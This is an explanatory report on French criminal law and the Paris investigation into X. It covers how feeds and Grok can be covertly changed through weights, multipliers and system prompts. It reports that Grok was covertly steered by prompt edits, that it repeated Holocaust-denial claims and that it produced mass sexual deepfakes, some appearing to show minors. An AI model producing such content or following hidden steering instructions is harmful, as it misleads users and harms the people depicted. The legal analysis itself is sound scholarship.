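# Criminal law and covert manipulation of AI and recommender systems by their owners

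## What is a covert change to a feed or an AI model, and who can make one?

A recommender system is software that chooses and orders the posts, videos or products each user sees; the list it produces is the feed. AI models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Grok, answer users' questions in text. The company that controls such a system can change it at any time, for every user at once, without any visible sign on the screen. A covert change is one that stays hidden from users or contradicts what the company has told them.

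Most countries criminalise breaking into computers and tampering with data. Legislators wrote these laws mainly with hackers in mind, and it is unclear whether they also cover a company that covertly changes its own system. French prosecutors have raised that question with a criminal investigation of X, formerly Twitter, which Elon Musk bought in 2022. The answer depends partly on what a person alters when they change a feed or a model, and on what permission they had to do it.

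### How a feed ranks posts

In 2023, Twitter described how it chose posts for its "For You" feed. Users were posting about 500 million times a day. Each time a user loaded the feed, software selected roughly 1,500 candidate posts, on average half from accounts the user followed and half from accounts the user did not follow. A neural network trained on how people had reacted to earlier posts then estimated how likely the user was to like each post, repost it, reply to it or react in other ways. Rules and filters then removed some posts and moved others. This process ran about five billion times a day.

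Between the estimates and the final order sits a simple sum. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, set it out in an analysis for the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech research centre at Columbia University. The system multiplies each estimated chance by a weight, a number that expresses how much the company values that action, and adds up the results. Posts with higher totals rank higher. Here is the sum for one imaginary post:

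| Action | Estimated chance | Weight | Chance × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.050 |
| Repost | 0.02 | 1 | 0.020 |
| Reply | 0.01 | 13.5 | 0.135 |
| Score | | | 0.205 |

A rival post with a score of 0.30 would appear above this one. Now suppose that somebody adds a rule doubling the score of everything this author writes. The post rises to 0.41 and overtakes the rival. Neither post has changed, and neither have the reader's tastes. The reader sees two posts in a different order and has no means of telling why. (Any multiplier above about 1.46 would have been enough.)

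Changing a weight also reorders the feed, but a weight applies to every account's posts, whereas a multiplier can single out one account. The like and reply weights in the table match the 2023 values in the *Engagement Weight Calculator*, an independent reading of Twitter's published code. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026), an article in the Russian security press, reports that the reply weight was 5 by August 2026, when X published its working settings. With that weight, the imaginary post scores only 0.12, as does every other post with the same estimates.

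Some weights are negative. In the August 2026 settings, a predicted "not interested" counted for −43.2 and a predicted report to moderators for −234. X's developers explained that the report weight applies to the chance that a given viewer will report the post, which is on average more than a thousand times smaller than the chance of a like. They were correcting readers who had concluded that one report cancelled out 468 likes.

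Multipliers are a normal part of such a system. X's settings reduced the scores of posts from accounts the user did not follow to 75 per cent, and lowered an author's score with each repeat appearance in one feed, to a minimum of a quarter. Filters can have a similar effect. X attaches safety labels to some posts, and certain labels keep a post out of recommendations to strangers while leaving it visible to the author's followers. Antipov points out that the author still sees the post on their profile and gets reactions from regular readers, but new readers stop arriving.

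A multiplier's effect on the size of an author's audience is harder to determine. In 2023 Twitter multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by between two and four, but Narayanan warned that this did not mean two to four times as many readers. The score only determines the order of posts. In the example above, doubling it moved the post up one place. The gain in readers depends on the competing posts and on how people then react, and only a company that has run the experiment knows how large it is.

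Twitter also kept the weights outside the main code, because its engineers adjusted them often and could then do so without releasing new software. The frequent adjustments seem to have continued. Mick, an X user who follows the public code, wrote in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that, by his reading, the weight on "not interested" moved four times between August and early December 2026, from −43.2 to −55.72. An improper boost can therefore look much like routine tuning, since both can be a change of a few characters in a settings file. Narayanan wrote in a background essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that a platform has "almost complete control over what to recommend a user".

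### How a company changes an AI model

A chatbot's model produces text by repeatedly predicting what should come next, given all the text it has received so far. That text normally starts with the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the company writes and the software places ahead of every user's message. Users do not usually see it. Adding one sentence to the system prompt can alter answers in every conversation until someone deletes it, without changing the model itself, which is a very large file of numbers. The method is quick and inexpensive but imprecise, since an instruction about one subject can also affect answers about others.

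In further training, the company gives the model new examples or scores its answers, and an automatic procedure adjusts the numbers in the model's file until the preferred answers become more likely. The finished model contains no readable statement of the new tendency, so somebody looking for it would have to examine the training data and the company's records, or infer it from the model's answers.

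An output filter is a separate program that checks a model's finished answer and can block or replace it before the user sees it. It doesn't change the prompt or the model. A company can use one to stop a chatbot from giving instructions for making a weapon, but it could also use one to suppress criticism of its chairman.

### Outsiders, employees and owners

An outsider has no right to access or change the system. Someone who steals an engineer's password and rewrites the weights plainly breaks computer-crime laws, even if the new feed is better than the old one.

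An employee with a valid password, and perhaps the job of changing the system, may still lack permission for a particular change. xAI, the Musk company that makes Grok, has twice explained a change to Grok this way. In February 2025 users noticed a new line in Grok's system prompt directing it to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Igor Babuschkin, one of xAI's founders, confirmed the edit and said an employee had made it "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation" (Fortune, 2025). In further posts, collected by eWeek, he added that the employee had seen negative posts on X and thought the line would help, and that code reviewers had missed it. By this account, Musk was not involved. xAI removed the line after users pointed it out.

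The second incident began on 14 May 2025, at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, when somebody changed the prompt of the Grok account that replies to posts on X. For several hours Grok kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, even when a baseball podcast had asked about a player's statistics, as 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) describes. xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" that directed Grok to give a particular response on a political topic. It also said that the change had bypassed its review process for prompts, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). The company promised new checks on its staff and, as IT-Online reported, said it would publish Grok's prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub. Its statement implied that an employee was responsible but named nobody. Engadget's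 *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* notes that xAI did not disclose what had happened to the personnel involved.

Both explanations come from xAI, which had an interest in giving them because blaming a rogue employee makes the company look like a victim of the change rather than responsible for it. The explanations also have different legal implications. If reviewers missed the February edit, the employee may have been authorized to submit it, and the company's procedure failed. An employee who evades review, as xAI said happened in May, is much closer to acting without permission.

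The owner is the company or person that controls the system and is normally entitled to change it. The term also covers engineers who carry out the owner's orders, because they act with the company's permission. The best-known reported example of an owner changing a feed dates from February 2023. According to *Yes, Elon Musk created a special system*, an article in the technology newsletter Platformer, Musk was angry that his post about the Super Bowl had drawn about 9.1 million views while President Biden's had drawn nearly 29 million. Around 80 people worked on the problem through the night, under threat of dismissal. By Monday afternoon they had installed code that let Musk's posts skip the usual filters and multiplied their scores by 1,000. The code also exempted Musk from the rule that stops one account from flooding the feed. It was called the "power user multiplier" inside the company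 and reportedly applied only to him.

If that factor worked like the multiplier in the example above, a post by Musk with a natural score of 0.0004 would have ranked above the rival at 0.30. One internal estimate was that over 90 per cent of Musk's followers were seeing the posts. Platformer reported a day later that the boost was still in place at a lower factor.

Musk denied the claim, calling the article "bogus" and blaming a "disgruntled employee" (Fortune, 2023). On 17 February he wrote that six months of figures for his likes and views showed it to be false, though he conceded that Twitter had briefly had a bug (Engadget, *Elon Musk reportedly had his own tweets prioritized out of jealousy*, 2023). His rebuttal is weaker than it sounds, because a boost that ran at full strength for a day or two would show only faintly in six months of figures. The newsletter's account is detailed and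 relies on unnamed insiders and internal documents, but it remains a press report that Musk disputes.

The wording of a change to an AI model can reveal little about what kind of actor made it. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that xAI altered Grok's system prompt in July 2025 so that the model would assume media viewpoints are biased, and that users complained of a tilt to the right. The February edit had also steered Grok away from certain sources. xAI disowned that edit as one employee's mistake, whereas the July edit was the company's own. An offence that depends on whether a change was permitted could treat the two edits quite differently, even if they had the same effect on users.

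### Announced, unannounced and misdescribed changes

Some changes are public from the start. In October 2026 Musk announced two changes to X's recommendation algorithm, and Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* told readers what might now appear in their feeds. Users may dislike such changes, but the company has not hidden them.

Many other changes go unannounced for ordinary reasons. A company that adjusts its weights every few weeks will not notify users each time, and explaining every new spam filter would help spammers. Silence alone is therefore poor evidence of wrongdoing. It deserves more scrutiny when the company has discussed the subject but left out the important part. In 2023, Twitter advertised on its subscription page that replies by paying users would get priority, but did not mention that their ordinary posts would get a boost too. Narayanan thought the boost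 to ordinary posts was much more significant, and it came to light when Twitter published its code.

A company can also publish a change without announcing it. In February 2025, users found the line about Musk and Trump in Grok's system prompt because xAI had left the prompt open to inspection, though nobody had told them the line was there.

A misdescribed change involves a false statement. For example, a company might tell users that it treats all accounts alike while it applies a multiplier to one of them. The February 2023 episode fits this description if the newsletter's account is right and Musk's denial is wrong. If a bug caused the surge, as Musk suggested, the surge was an error, not a hidden policy. The distinction matters in law because deception offences generally require a false statement or a misleading omission, while tampering offences concern what someone did to the system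 and may apply regardless of what users heard about it.

### What a criminal case requires

A criminal conviction normally needs a prohibited act and a guilty state of mind, which for serious offences usually means intent. The French Penal Code makes this the general rule, with exceptions for some offences of negligence. For a feed, the act might be altering data or interfering with how the system works, and the intent is doing so knowingly. If a bug multiplies one person's scores by 1,000, the feed has changed but nobody intended it. A manager who asks for a boost does intend a change, but the act is missing if the engineers never build it. Someone who knowingly alters a system without permission may be guilty even if they meant to help, as xAI's employee did, according to Babuschkin.

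In English-speaking countries, the prosecution must also prove its case beyond reasonable doubt. French judges must reach an *intime conviction*, a settled personal certainty, and any doubt benefits the accused. In France, a company can itself stand trial for offences that its governing bodies or representatives commit on its behalf. It is not usually guilty if an employee defies company policy, but it can be if its leaders ordered the offence.

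Unlike prosecutors, regulators enforce duties that the law places on a business, such as the duty under the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) to explain the main factors behind a recommender system. A regulator can demand information and fine the company, generally without showing that any named person meant to do wrong, but it cannot send anyone to prison. A covert change could lead to both a criminal case and a regulatory one, or it could breach a duty to inform users without being a crime.

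French criminal cases of this sort usually begin with a preliminary inquiry, in which the prosecutor directs the police. If the case is complex, the prosecutor can pass it to an investigating judge (*juge d'instruction*), who must look for evidence both for and against the suspect. The judge can order searches and appoint technical experts. If there is serious or consistent evidence against a suspect, the judge may place them under formal investigation (*mise en examen*), which gives their lawyers access to the case file and lets the defence ask for further inquiries. This is not a conviction and may not lead to a trial, since the judge can either drop the case or send it to court at the end of the investigation. *Tracking the Paris Prosecutor's Investigation into Elon Musk's X* (Hendrix, 2026) records that the Paris prosecutor moved the X case from the preliminary inquiry to investigating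 judges on 6 May 2026.

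## What are French prosecutors investigating at X, and where does the case stand?

Paris prosecutors suspect X and its managers of distorting how the platform's system works. Since late 2025 they have added suspicions about child abuse images, sexual deepfakes, Holocaust denial and personal data. Investigating judges have had the case since May 2026. No court has ruled on whether the allegations are true. As of early December 2026, there is no public report that a judge has placed Elon Musk or any other suspect under formal investigation.

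### Two reports on one day

On 12 January 2025, the cybercrime section of the Paris public prosecutor's office received two reports about the supposed use of X's algorithm for foreign interference. One came from a member of parliament and the other from a senior official at a French public institution. The office described both reports in a statement six months later (Parquet de Paris, 2025).

The member of parliament was Éric Bothorel, a member of President Emmanuel Macron's centrist party who has worked on cybersecurity. According to AFP's *France probes X over claims algorithm enabled 'foreign interference'* (2025), he warned of "recent changes to the X algorithm" and of Musk's personal interventions in running the platform. He also complained that X offered a narrower range of voices than before and that the criteria behind its changes and moderation decisions were unclear. In his letter,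 he called Musk's involvement in several European elections a danger to democracy (Goury-Laffont and Marzolf, *France opens probe into Musk's X over algorithm*, 2025).

The weekly *Le Canard enchaîné* reported in February 2025 that the official was a director of cybersecurity in the public administration. He alleged a "major modification in the algorithm" and wrote that X now offered users a huge amount of hateful, racist and homophobic political content in order to skew democratic debate in France.

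In the passages that AFP and Politico quoted, neither man identifies a weight, a multiplier or the date of a change. They mostly describe what the feed had come to look like. A feed can fill with hostile political posts because the company has boosted them, or because more people are writing or reacting to them. The reports gave prosecutors a reason to look for a covert change but did not establish that there was one.

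The European Commission had been investigating X under the DSA since December 2023 and had accused it of breaches in July 2024, but Bothorel told the news site Euractiv, in an article that Kyiv Post carried, that he acted "in light of the silence from European authorities". In the same month that Bothorel acted, Aurore Lalucq, a French member of the European Parliament, reported X to Arcom, the French media regulator. Arcom referred the complaint to Ireland, where X has its European headquarters.

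On 7 February 2025 the prosecutor's office confirmed that it was looking into Bothorel's report. It told Politico that he had complained of biased algorithms "likely to have distorted the operation of an automated data processing system". The Penal Code uses that last term (*système de traitement automatisé de données*) for a computer system, so a complaint about political balance could be treated as a computer offence. Deccan Herald (2025) reported that prosecutors and specialised assistants were carrying out the first technical checks.

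### The gendarmerie takes over

On 9 July 2025 the prosecutor handed the investigation to the national gendarmerie, a police force with military status. By then the office had its own checks to rely on, along with contributions from French researchers and material from public institutions. It directed the inquiry at X as a company and at individuals, whom it did not name. It listed two suspected offences:

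- altering the functioning (*altération du fonctionnement*) of an automated data-processing system
- fraudulently extracting data from such a system

The prosecutor added the aggravating circumstance of an organised gang (*bande organisée*) to both alleged offences. This circumstance applies when a group has prepared the offence, and it raises the maximum penalty.

Both reports were about foreign interference, but prosecutors did not list it as an offence. A 2024 French law makes it an aggravating circumstance for certain crimes. AFP noted that prosecutors had not applied the aggravating circumstance but could do so later, and it does not appear in their February or May 2026 lists. A court could convict X of the listed offences without finding that anyone had acted for a foreign power.

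### Grok widens the case

In November 2025 the investigation expanded from X's feed to its chatbot, Grok. Grok had written in French that the gas chambers at Auschwitz-Birkenau were designed for "disinfection with Zyklon B against typhus", a standard claim of Holocaust deniers. Denying the Holocaust is a crime in France. *Paris prosecutors raid X offices as part of investigation* (Corbet, 2026) also reports that Grok later wrote that its reply was wrong and had been deleted.

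Prosecutors also began to investigate complicity in possessing and distributing child abuse images. They said that in 2025 X had replaced SAFER, a child-protection tool, with its own system. X's reports to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children fell by 81.4 per cent between June and October that year, according to Emirates 24/7's *Why French prosecutors are investigating Elon Musk's X*. The new system may have missed material that SAFER would have caught, but a change in what X counted or reported could also explain the fall. In public, prosecutors have been much more specific about the replacement of SAFER than about the feed, naming the tool, the year and the fall in reports.

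The investigation widened a second time in January 2026, after users had been asking Grok to undress people in photographs and it had produced large numbers of sexual deepfakes, which are realistic fabricated images of real people. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit, estimated that Grok made three million sexualised images in 11 days and that about 23,000 of them appeared to show minors (Turki, 2026, *Elon Musk skips probe as France investigates X*). Bothorel and another member of parliament, Arthur Delaporte, contacted the prosecutor on 2 January, and Durand, Herrero and Marzolf (2026) reported the same day that the office would investigate.

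In both expansions of the investigation, prosecutors can pursue X over text or images that Grok produced without showing that anyone secretly altered the model. The public statements contain no allegation that anyone did.

### A search and an empty chair

The cybercrime section and the gendarmerie's cyber unit searched X's French offices on 3 February 2026, with Europol, the European Union's police agency, present. In a statement that day, the Parquet de Paris (2026) listed seven suspected offences. It had also summoned Musk and Linda Yaccarino, X's chief executive from May 2023 to July 2025, to voluntary interviews in Paris on 20 April. X employees were to appear as witnesses that same week. The statement described Musk and Yaccarino as the platform's managers "de fait et de droit" (in fact and in law) at the time of the events. Yaccarino held the formal post, so "in fact" presumably refers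 to Musk, who owned the company.

The prosecutor's office called its approach "constructive" and said the interviews would let the two managers explain their position and any steps they planned to take to bring X into line with French law.

Neither Musk nor Yaccarino came for a voluntary interview (*audition libre*), which is a way of questioning a suspect without an arrest. Jabkhiro and Patton (2026), in *Elon Musk does not appear at hearing in French prosecutors' X probe*, explain that attendance was formally mandatory and that prosecutors could not use force to bring Musk in, but that they can decide to place a person who ignores a summons in police custody. That power has little effect while the person stays in the United States. The prosecutor noted the absences and said they did not hinder the investigation. By this time the office had also alerted the US securities regulator to possible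 market manipulation, and the US Justice Department had reportedly refused to help with the French case.

### The nine counts

On 6 May 2026 the prosecutor opened a judicial investigation, which put investigating judges in charge. The Parquet de Paris (2026) published the nine counts the next day. The table groups them by subject and shows in which of the office's three main statements each first appeared.

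| Count | Subject | First listed |
|---|---|---|
| Falsifying the functioning of an automated data-processing system, as an organised gang | Manipulation of the system | July 2025, as "altération" |
| Fraudulently extracting data from such a system, as an organised gang | Data | July 2025 |
| Collecting personal data by fraudulent, unfair or unlawful means | Personal data | May 2026 |
| Processing personal data without measures to keep it secure | Personal data | May 2026 |
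| Violating the secrecy of electronic correspondence | Personal data | May 2026 |
| Complicity in possessing child abuse images and in distributing them as an organised gang | Content | February 2026 |
| Distributing sexual deepfakes of people who had not consented | Content | February 2026 |
| Denying a crime against humanity, with Grok facilitating the denial | Content | February 2026 |
| Running an online platform to enable illicit transactions, as an organised gang | Content and users' dealings | February 2026, as running an illicit platform |

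Only the first count concerns manipulation of the system. The extraction count, which has accompanied it since July 2025, concerns taking data out of a computer system. The prosecutor has not said publicly who took which data. According to Jabkhiro and Patton, the suspicion is that X itself improperly extracted its users' data.

The case could therefore end without settling whether an owner commits a crime by covertly changing its own feed. The judges could drop the falsification count and send the rest to trial, and a conviction over child abuse images or deepfakes would not decide what the law on tampering covers.

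### From "altération" to "falsification"

The prosecutor has changed the name of the manipulation offence. In July 2025 it was *altération* of the system's functioning, but by February 2026 it had become *falsification*, the term also used in the May list. The statements do not cite article numbers, but both names appear to refer to Article 323-2 of the Penal Code, which makes it an offence to hinder or distort (*fausser*) the functioning of such a system.

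The office gave no reason for the new name, which may be a drafting choice with no legal effect. However, *falsification* is closer to the verb in the Code and describes a possible crime more clearly than "alteration", which could also cover the routine changes X's engineers make to the ranking system every few weeks. Falsifying the functioning of a system presumably means making it depart from the way it is supposed to work. Prosecutors would then have to show how X's feed was supposed to work, and they have not said publicly what standard they have in mind.

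In the three statements, the prosecutor did not identify a piece of code, a date, a person who made the alleged alteration or an account that gained from it. The May statement does not make clear whether the allegedly falsified system is the feed, Grok or something else, though the reports of January 2025 point to the feed. Jabkhiro and Patton write that X's algorithms allegedly distorted the treatment of content, but do not say how. Platformer's disputed account of February 2023 was more specific, giving a multiplier for the boost, who benefited and the weekend it happened. The prosecutor has not said whether that episode is part of the case.

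The investigators may know much more than they have published, because French criminal investigations are secret by law and a prosecutor may release only limited information about them. This gap in the public record is a reason not to judge the manipulation count either way.

### What the prosecutor asked the judges to do

The prosecutor asked the judges to place five suspects under formal investigation: Musk, Yaccarino, X Corp, xAI and X.AI Holdings Corp. X Corp runs the social network, and X.AI Holdings is the parent company Musk created when he merged X Corp with xAI in 2025. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, is not on the list, although it announced the day before the February search that it had acquired xAI.

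English-language reports often call this a request for charges. Newsday (2026), for example, reported that French prosecutors were "seeking charges" against Musk and X. The shorthand is reasonable but can mislead, because an American prosecutor who files charges is normally ready to take the defendant to court, whereas French judges are still gathering evidence at this stage.

The judges do not have to agree, and they can place a suspect under formal investigation for some counts and not others. If the evidence is too weak for that, they can make the person an assisted witness (*témoin assisté*). An assisted witness gets a lawyer and access to the file, and the judges cannot send someone with that status to trial. The judges may also classify the alleged facts as a different offence, but they may not investigate new facts unless the prosecutor adds them to the case.

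The evidence may well differ from one suspect to another. Yaccarino was in charge of X during much of the period that Bothorel complained about, but she left in July 2025, months before Grok's post about Auschwitz and the wave of deepfakes. The prosecutor's public list includes five suspects and nine counts but does not show which counts apply to which suspect.

Normally a judge summons the suspect, sets out the suspected offences in person and hears the suspect's response. The prosecutor asked the judges to try this first and, if the suspects fail to appear, to issue a "mandat valant mise en examen", a warrant equivalent to formal investigation. Without such a warrant, a suspect could stall a case indefinitely by staying abroad. Under French law, a judge can issue an arrest warrant for someone living abroad if the suspected offence carries a prison sentence. If the police cannot carry out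 the warrant, the suspect counts as being under formal investigation, and the judge can complete the case and send it to trial if the evidence is sufficient.

A warrant of this kind could not be enforced by itself in the United States, where France would have to request extradition, but Musk would risk arrest if he travelled to France. The prosecutor used the same wording for all five suspects, though it is less clear how the procedure would work for the three companies, which cannot be arrested.

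### X's denials

X has denied wrongdoing throughout. Before the criminal inquiry became public, X's French director, Laurent Buanec, said that the company had "strict, clear and public rules" against hateful speech and that its engineers had built the algorithm to avoid offering users such content. On 21 July 2025 the company called Bothorel's claim that it had manipulated its algorithm for foreign interference "completely false". AFP's *Musk's X calls French foreign interference probe 'politically motivated'* (2025) reports that X also accused the authorities of distorting French law "to serve a political agenda" and to restrict free speech, and that it refused to hand over its recommendation algorithm.

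X also complained that the authorities had chosen biased experts to examine the algorithm, naming David Chavalarias, a mathematician, and Maziyar Panahi, a computer scientist. Both had been involved in HelloQuitteX, a project that helped people move from X to other networks. If either man were to act as a technical expert in the case, X could fairly challenge his involvement on that ground. But the prosecutor had mentioned only contributions from French researchers, without naming anyone, and one researcher threatened to sue X for falsely linking him to the investigation (Belanger, 2025, *Researcher threatens X with lawsuit after falsely linking him to French probe*).

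X also objected to the organised-gang label, which it said prosecutors usually reserve for drug cartels and the mafia. The label gives police wider powers, including, according to X, the power to tap its employees' personal devices. Bloomberg Law's *X Says it Will Resist 'Politically Motivated' French Probe* (2025) quotes X's complaint that it "remains in the dark as to the specific allegations". On the manipulation count, this was a fair description of the public record in July 2025, and it still is. The prosecutor now wants a formal investigation, which would address the complaint by giving X's lawyers access to the case file.

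After the search in February 2026, X called the operation an "abusive act of law enforcement theater" and the allegations "baseless", in a statement that LexisNexis reproduced. The prosecutor had given X some grounds for the complaint about theater, having announced the search on X while it was under way and said in the same message that the office was leaving the platform. Musk called the search a "political attack", according to Hendrix. When the case moved to the judges in May, he replied with an insult in French and did not address the counts, according to The Peninsula.

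The accusation that the investigation is politically motivated has some basis. Bothorel belongs to the president's party, and his complaint was partly about which political voices X's users hear. After prosecutors announced the investigation in July 2025, he said that democracy was too fragile for platform owners to tell people what to think or whom to vote for. Influencing opinion is not among the offences the prosecutor has listed. In October 2026, France's foreign minister accused Musk of "online harassment" of European leaders and warned of interference in the 2027 presidential election (Oduah, 2026, *France accuses Elon Musk of 'online harassment' of Europe leaders*).

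Several facts also weigh against it. French prosecutors follow the justice minister's general policy, but since 2013 the law has barred the minister from giving them instructions in individual cases. Investigating judges, who are independent of the government, now control the case. Hendrix adds that much of the evidence is already public, which makes it harder for X to call the allegations baseless. This argument is strong for Grok's posts and images, which millions of people could see, but weak for the manipulation count, because the public has seen the complaints and X's denial and none of the technical evidence.

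### Since May 2026

There is no public report that the judges have summoned any of the five suspects, issued a warrant or ruled on a legal challenge from X. The lack of reports is weak evidence that nothing has happened, because the investigation is secret, judges do not usually announce a summons, and complex French cases often go months without public news.

The latest indication of the suspects' status dates from late August. It comes from Johanna Brousse, the deputy prosecutor who heads the cybercrime section and who led the investigation in which French police arrested Pavel Durov, the founder of Telegram, in August 2024. *Elon Musk : qui est Johanna Brousse* (Noude, 2026) described her book *Cybercombattante*, which was due out on 2 September, from extracts released before publication. In the book, Brousse called for Musk to be placed under formal investigation. She probably would not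 have called for this if the judges had already done it, although she must have written the book some time before it appeared. Once judges are in charge of a case, a French prosecutor is a party arguing for an outcome, so her call carries no more legal weight than the request of 6 May. Publishing a book about her struggle with Musk while the case is open may also give X further grounds to claim bias.

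Another report from August is much less certain. Godard (2026), in *La justice française repart à l'offensive contre Elon Musk et X*, wrote that several magistrates wanted to treat X as a co-author of its users' offences. The article appeared on a technology site, relied on unnamed press reports and used the conditional throughout. No prosecutor or judge has publicly confirmed the claim.

The idea would change the case if it proved true. The May counts accuse X of complicity in offences involving child abuse images, which means helping somebody else commit them, whereas a co-author commits the offence itself. European law protects companies that only host what others post, as long as they do not play an active part in selecting or approving it. To remove that protection, prosecutors could point to the recommender system, which selects posts for every user. That argument would hold X responsible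 for illegal posts because of how the feed ordinarily works, so prosecutors would not need to prove that anyone had covertly changed it.

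## Do France's computer-tampering offences reach an owner who changes its own system?

No French court has decided whether a company commits a tampering offence by covertly changing its own feed. The distortion offence, which Paris prosecutors appear to be using against X, contains no exception for owners. However, the Cour de cassation (2020), France's highest court for criminal cases, has held that people with the right to alter data commit no tampering offence if they delete some of it without hiding the deletion from the system's other users. The court has not decided whether an owner who hides a change commits an offence, or whether people who read a feed count as "users".

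### The offences and their penalties

Parliament created the first of these offences in 1988, in a computer fraud law that French lawyers call the Godfrain law after the deputy who proposed it. The offences now have their own chapter in the Penal Code. The table gives the maximum prison term and fine for an individual.

| Article | Act | State of mind | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 323-1 | Entering an automated data-processing system or staying in it | Fraudulently | 3 years and €100,000, or 5 years and €150,000 if the intrusion deletes or changes data or alters how the system works |
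| 323-2 | Hindering or distorting the functioning of a system | Intent | 5 years and €150,000 |
| 323-3 | Adding data to a system, or extracting, holding, copying, transmitting, deleting or changing the data in it | Fraudulently | 5 years and €150,000 |
| 323-3-1 | Importing, holding or supplying a tool designed or specially adapted for the offences above | Without a legitimate reason | As for the offence the tool serves |
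| 323-4 | Joining a group formed to prepare any of the offences above | Intent | As for the offence the group prepares |
| 323-4-1 | Committing an offence in Articles 323-1 to 323-3-1 as an organised gang | As for the offence itself | 10 years and €300,000 |

The first three offences carry seven years in prison and a €300,000 fine when the target is a State system that handles personal data. A court can fine a company up to five times as much as an individual, so X Corp would risk a €1.5 million fine on an organised-gang count. Article 323-3-2, in the same chapter, covers running an online platform to enable illicit transactions. It is one of the nine counts in the X case, but it does not concern changes to a system.

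"Fraudulently" has a special meaning in these offences. *De diverses variétés de piratages* (Françillon, 1998), a law professor's survey of early computer-crime cases, explains that in cases of unlawful access the courts required defendants to know that they were taking a right they did not have. The defendants did not need to deceive anyone or make money.

The current penalties date from January 2023, according to course slides from Université Paris-Saclay. An amendment by Vuilletet and Bergé had proposed them in October 2022, raising the basic sentence for unlawful access from two years to three, with similar increases for the aggravated forms. The rule on organised gangs changed at the same time. It had applied only to attacks on State systems that handle personal data, and *Amendement n° CL722* by Cubertafon, Lingemann and colleagues (2022) proposed deleting that restriction. Under the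 old rule, the organised-gang label would have added nothing to the maximum sentence in the X case. The longer sentence cannot apply to acts before the change. It covers the reported boost to Musk's posts in February 2023, which came less than three weeks after the change, but anything Twitter did to its feed in the first three months after Musk bought it would carry five years at most.

In practice, prosecutors use these offences mainly against outsiders. Parquet de Paris' *J3*, a 2023 presentation of the cybercrime section now handling the X case, gives two examples of the section's work: ransomware, which locks victims' files until they pay, and malicious software that makes cash machines dispense all their cash. In both, the attacker interferes with someone else's machine.

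### What Parliament removed from the 1988 text

Under the *Loi n° 88-19 du 5 janvier 1988 relative à la fraude informatique*, the distortion and data offences applied only to people who acted "intentionnellement et au mépris des droits d'autrui" (intentionally and with disregard for the rights of others). An owner could have argued that it disregarded no one's rights because nobody else had any rights in the system.

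Parliament reworded both offences when it replaced the whole Penal Code, with effect from March 1994. It replaced the old phrase, which referred to the rights of others, with "fraudulently" in the data offence and removed it without a substitute from the distortion offence. The chapter in the *Code pénal* uses "fraudulently" in Articles 323-1 and 323-3 but not in Article 323-2, which covers anyone who hinders or distorts (*entraver ou fausser*) the functioning of a system. The Code's general rule still requires intent.

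Read literally, Article 323-2 covers an engineer who takes the company's own server offline for a night of repairs, because the engineer knowingly hinders the functioning of a system. Nobody thinks this is a crime, so judges have to read some limit into the article. The most obvious limit is to require that the person had no right to hinder the system, as EU law does for the equivalent offence. But Parliament removed that condition from the article, and a prosecutor can argue that courts should not put it back.

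The 1994 rewording also changed the data offence. The 1988 version covered changes to data and to "leurs modes de traitement", the ways in which a system processes them, but the present Article 323-3 mentions only data. A ranking formula is a way of processing posts, so X could argue that Parliament took such changes out of the data offence. Prosecutors could answer that a weight in a settings file is stored data, so raising it from 1 to 1,000 literally changes data. Both arguments are reasonable, and this uncertainty helps to explain why the distortion offence is the more natural charge for a manipulated feed.

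Parliament never defined the system that these offences protect. During debate on the 1988 law, the law committee of the Sénat objected to this omission. The senators had proposed a definition, which described processing units, memory, software, data and connections that work together towards a given result. It did not become law, though French lawyers still cite it. X's servers and ranking software would easily count as such components. The requirement of a given result is harder to apply, because a feed has no single correct order against which a court could measure the result.

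The Parquet de Paris (2025) initially called the count against X *altération*, a word that Article 323-1 also uses for one consequence of unlawful entry. That article would be of little use against an owner, because an owner needs nobody's permission to enter its own system.

### The pharmacists' vanishing sales

The case behind the 2020 ruling (no. 18-84.755) began with a complaint from the French tax authorities in December 2010. Alliance Software had written a management program for pharmacies, and another company, Alliadis, sold it. A pharmacist could erase cash sales from the records by typing in a personal password, as long as the sales involved no prescription or payment by a third party and the accounts had not yet been closed. The pharmacist could then delete the file that listed the erasures by typing a few commands outside the program.

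The tax authorities accused the software companies, not the pharmacists, under Article 323-3-1, the offence of supplying a tool for tampering. A tool falls under that article only if somebody designed or adapted it to commit one of the offences in Articles 323-1 to 323-3. The courts therefore had to consider whether a pharmacist who used the function would commit such an offence. An investigating judge thought not and dropped the case in 2017. The appeal court in Poitiers agreed, and the Cour de cassation upheld its decision on 7 January 2020.

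The court held, in one sentence of reasoning, that a person with rights to access and modify the data cannot be charged with the offences in Articles 323-1 to 323-3 if they delete some of it without hiding the deletions from any other users the system may have ("sans les dissimuler à d'éventuels autres utilisateurs du système").

On its facts, the ruling favours X. The erasing function mainly helped pharmacists hide income from the tax authorities, who lost money when it worked. The court still did not treat tax inspectors as users of the system. They were outsiders who later relied on its output. If a feed's readers are in the same position, an owner can hide a change from them and keep the ruling's protection.

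"Other users" can be read narrowly or broadly. On the narrow reading, it means people who work with the same records, such as a partner in the pharmacy who opens the till data and finds sales missing. The phrase follows a mention of rights to access and modify data, which supports this reading. Ordinary readers of X have never had access to its weights, so a secret multiplier removes nothing they could previously see. On the broad reading, a user is anyone who connects to the system and uses its functions. A reader of X does this by logging in, sending data with every like and receiving a personalised feed, whereas a tax inspector examines a pharmacy's books after the event.

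Older cases give the broad reading some support. Françillon describes a 1996 judgment in which a Paris court convicted people of fraudulently remaining in an automated data-processing system. They had kept their Minitels, pre-web home terminals that reached paid services over the telephone line, connected to game services to collect prizes. They had entered lawfully, through a service open to the public. If a member of the public can commit an offence by remaining in a system, it is hard to see why that person would not be one of its users. Even so, the narrow reading fits the facts of the pharmacy case better, and a judge who adopted the broad one would be extending that ruling.

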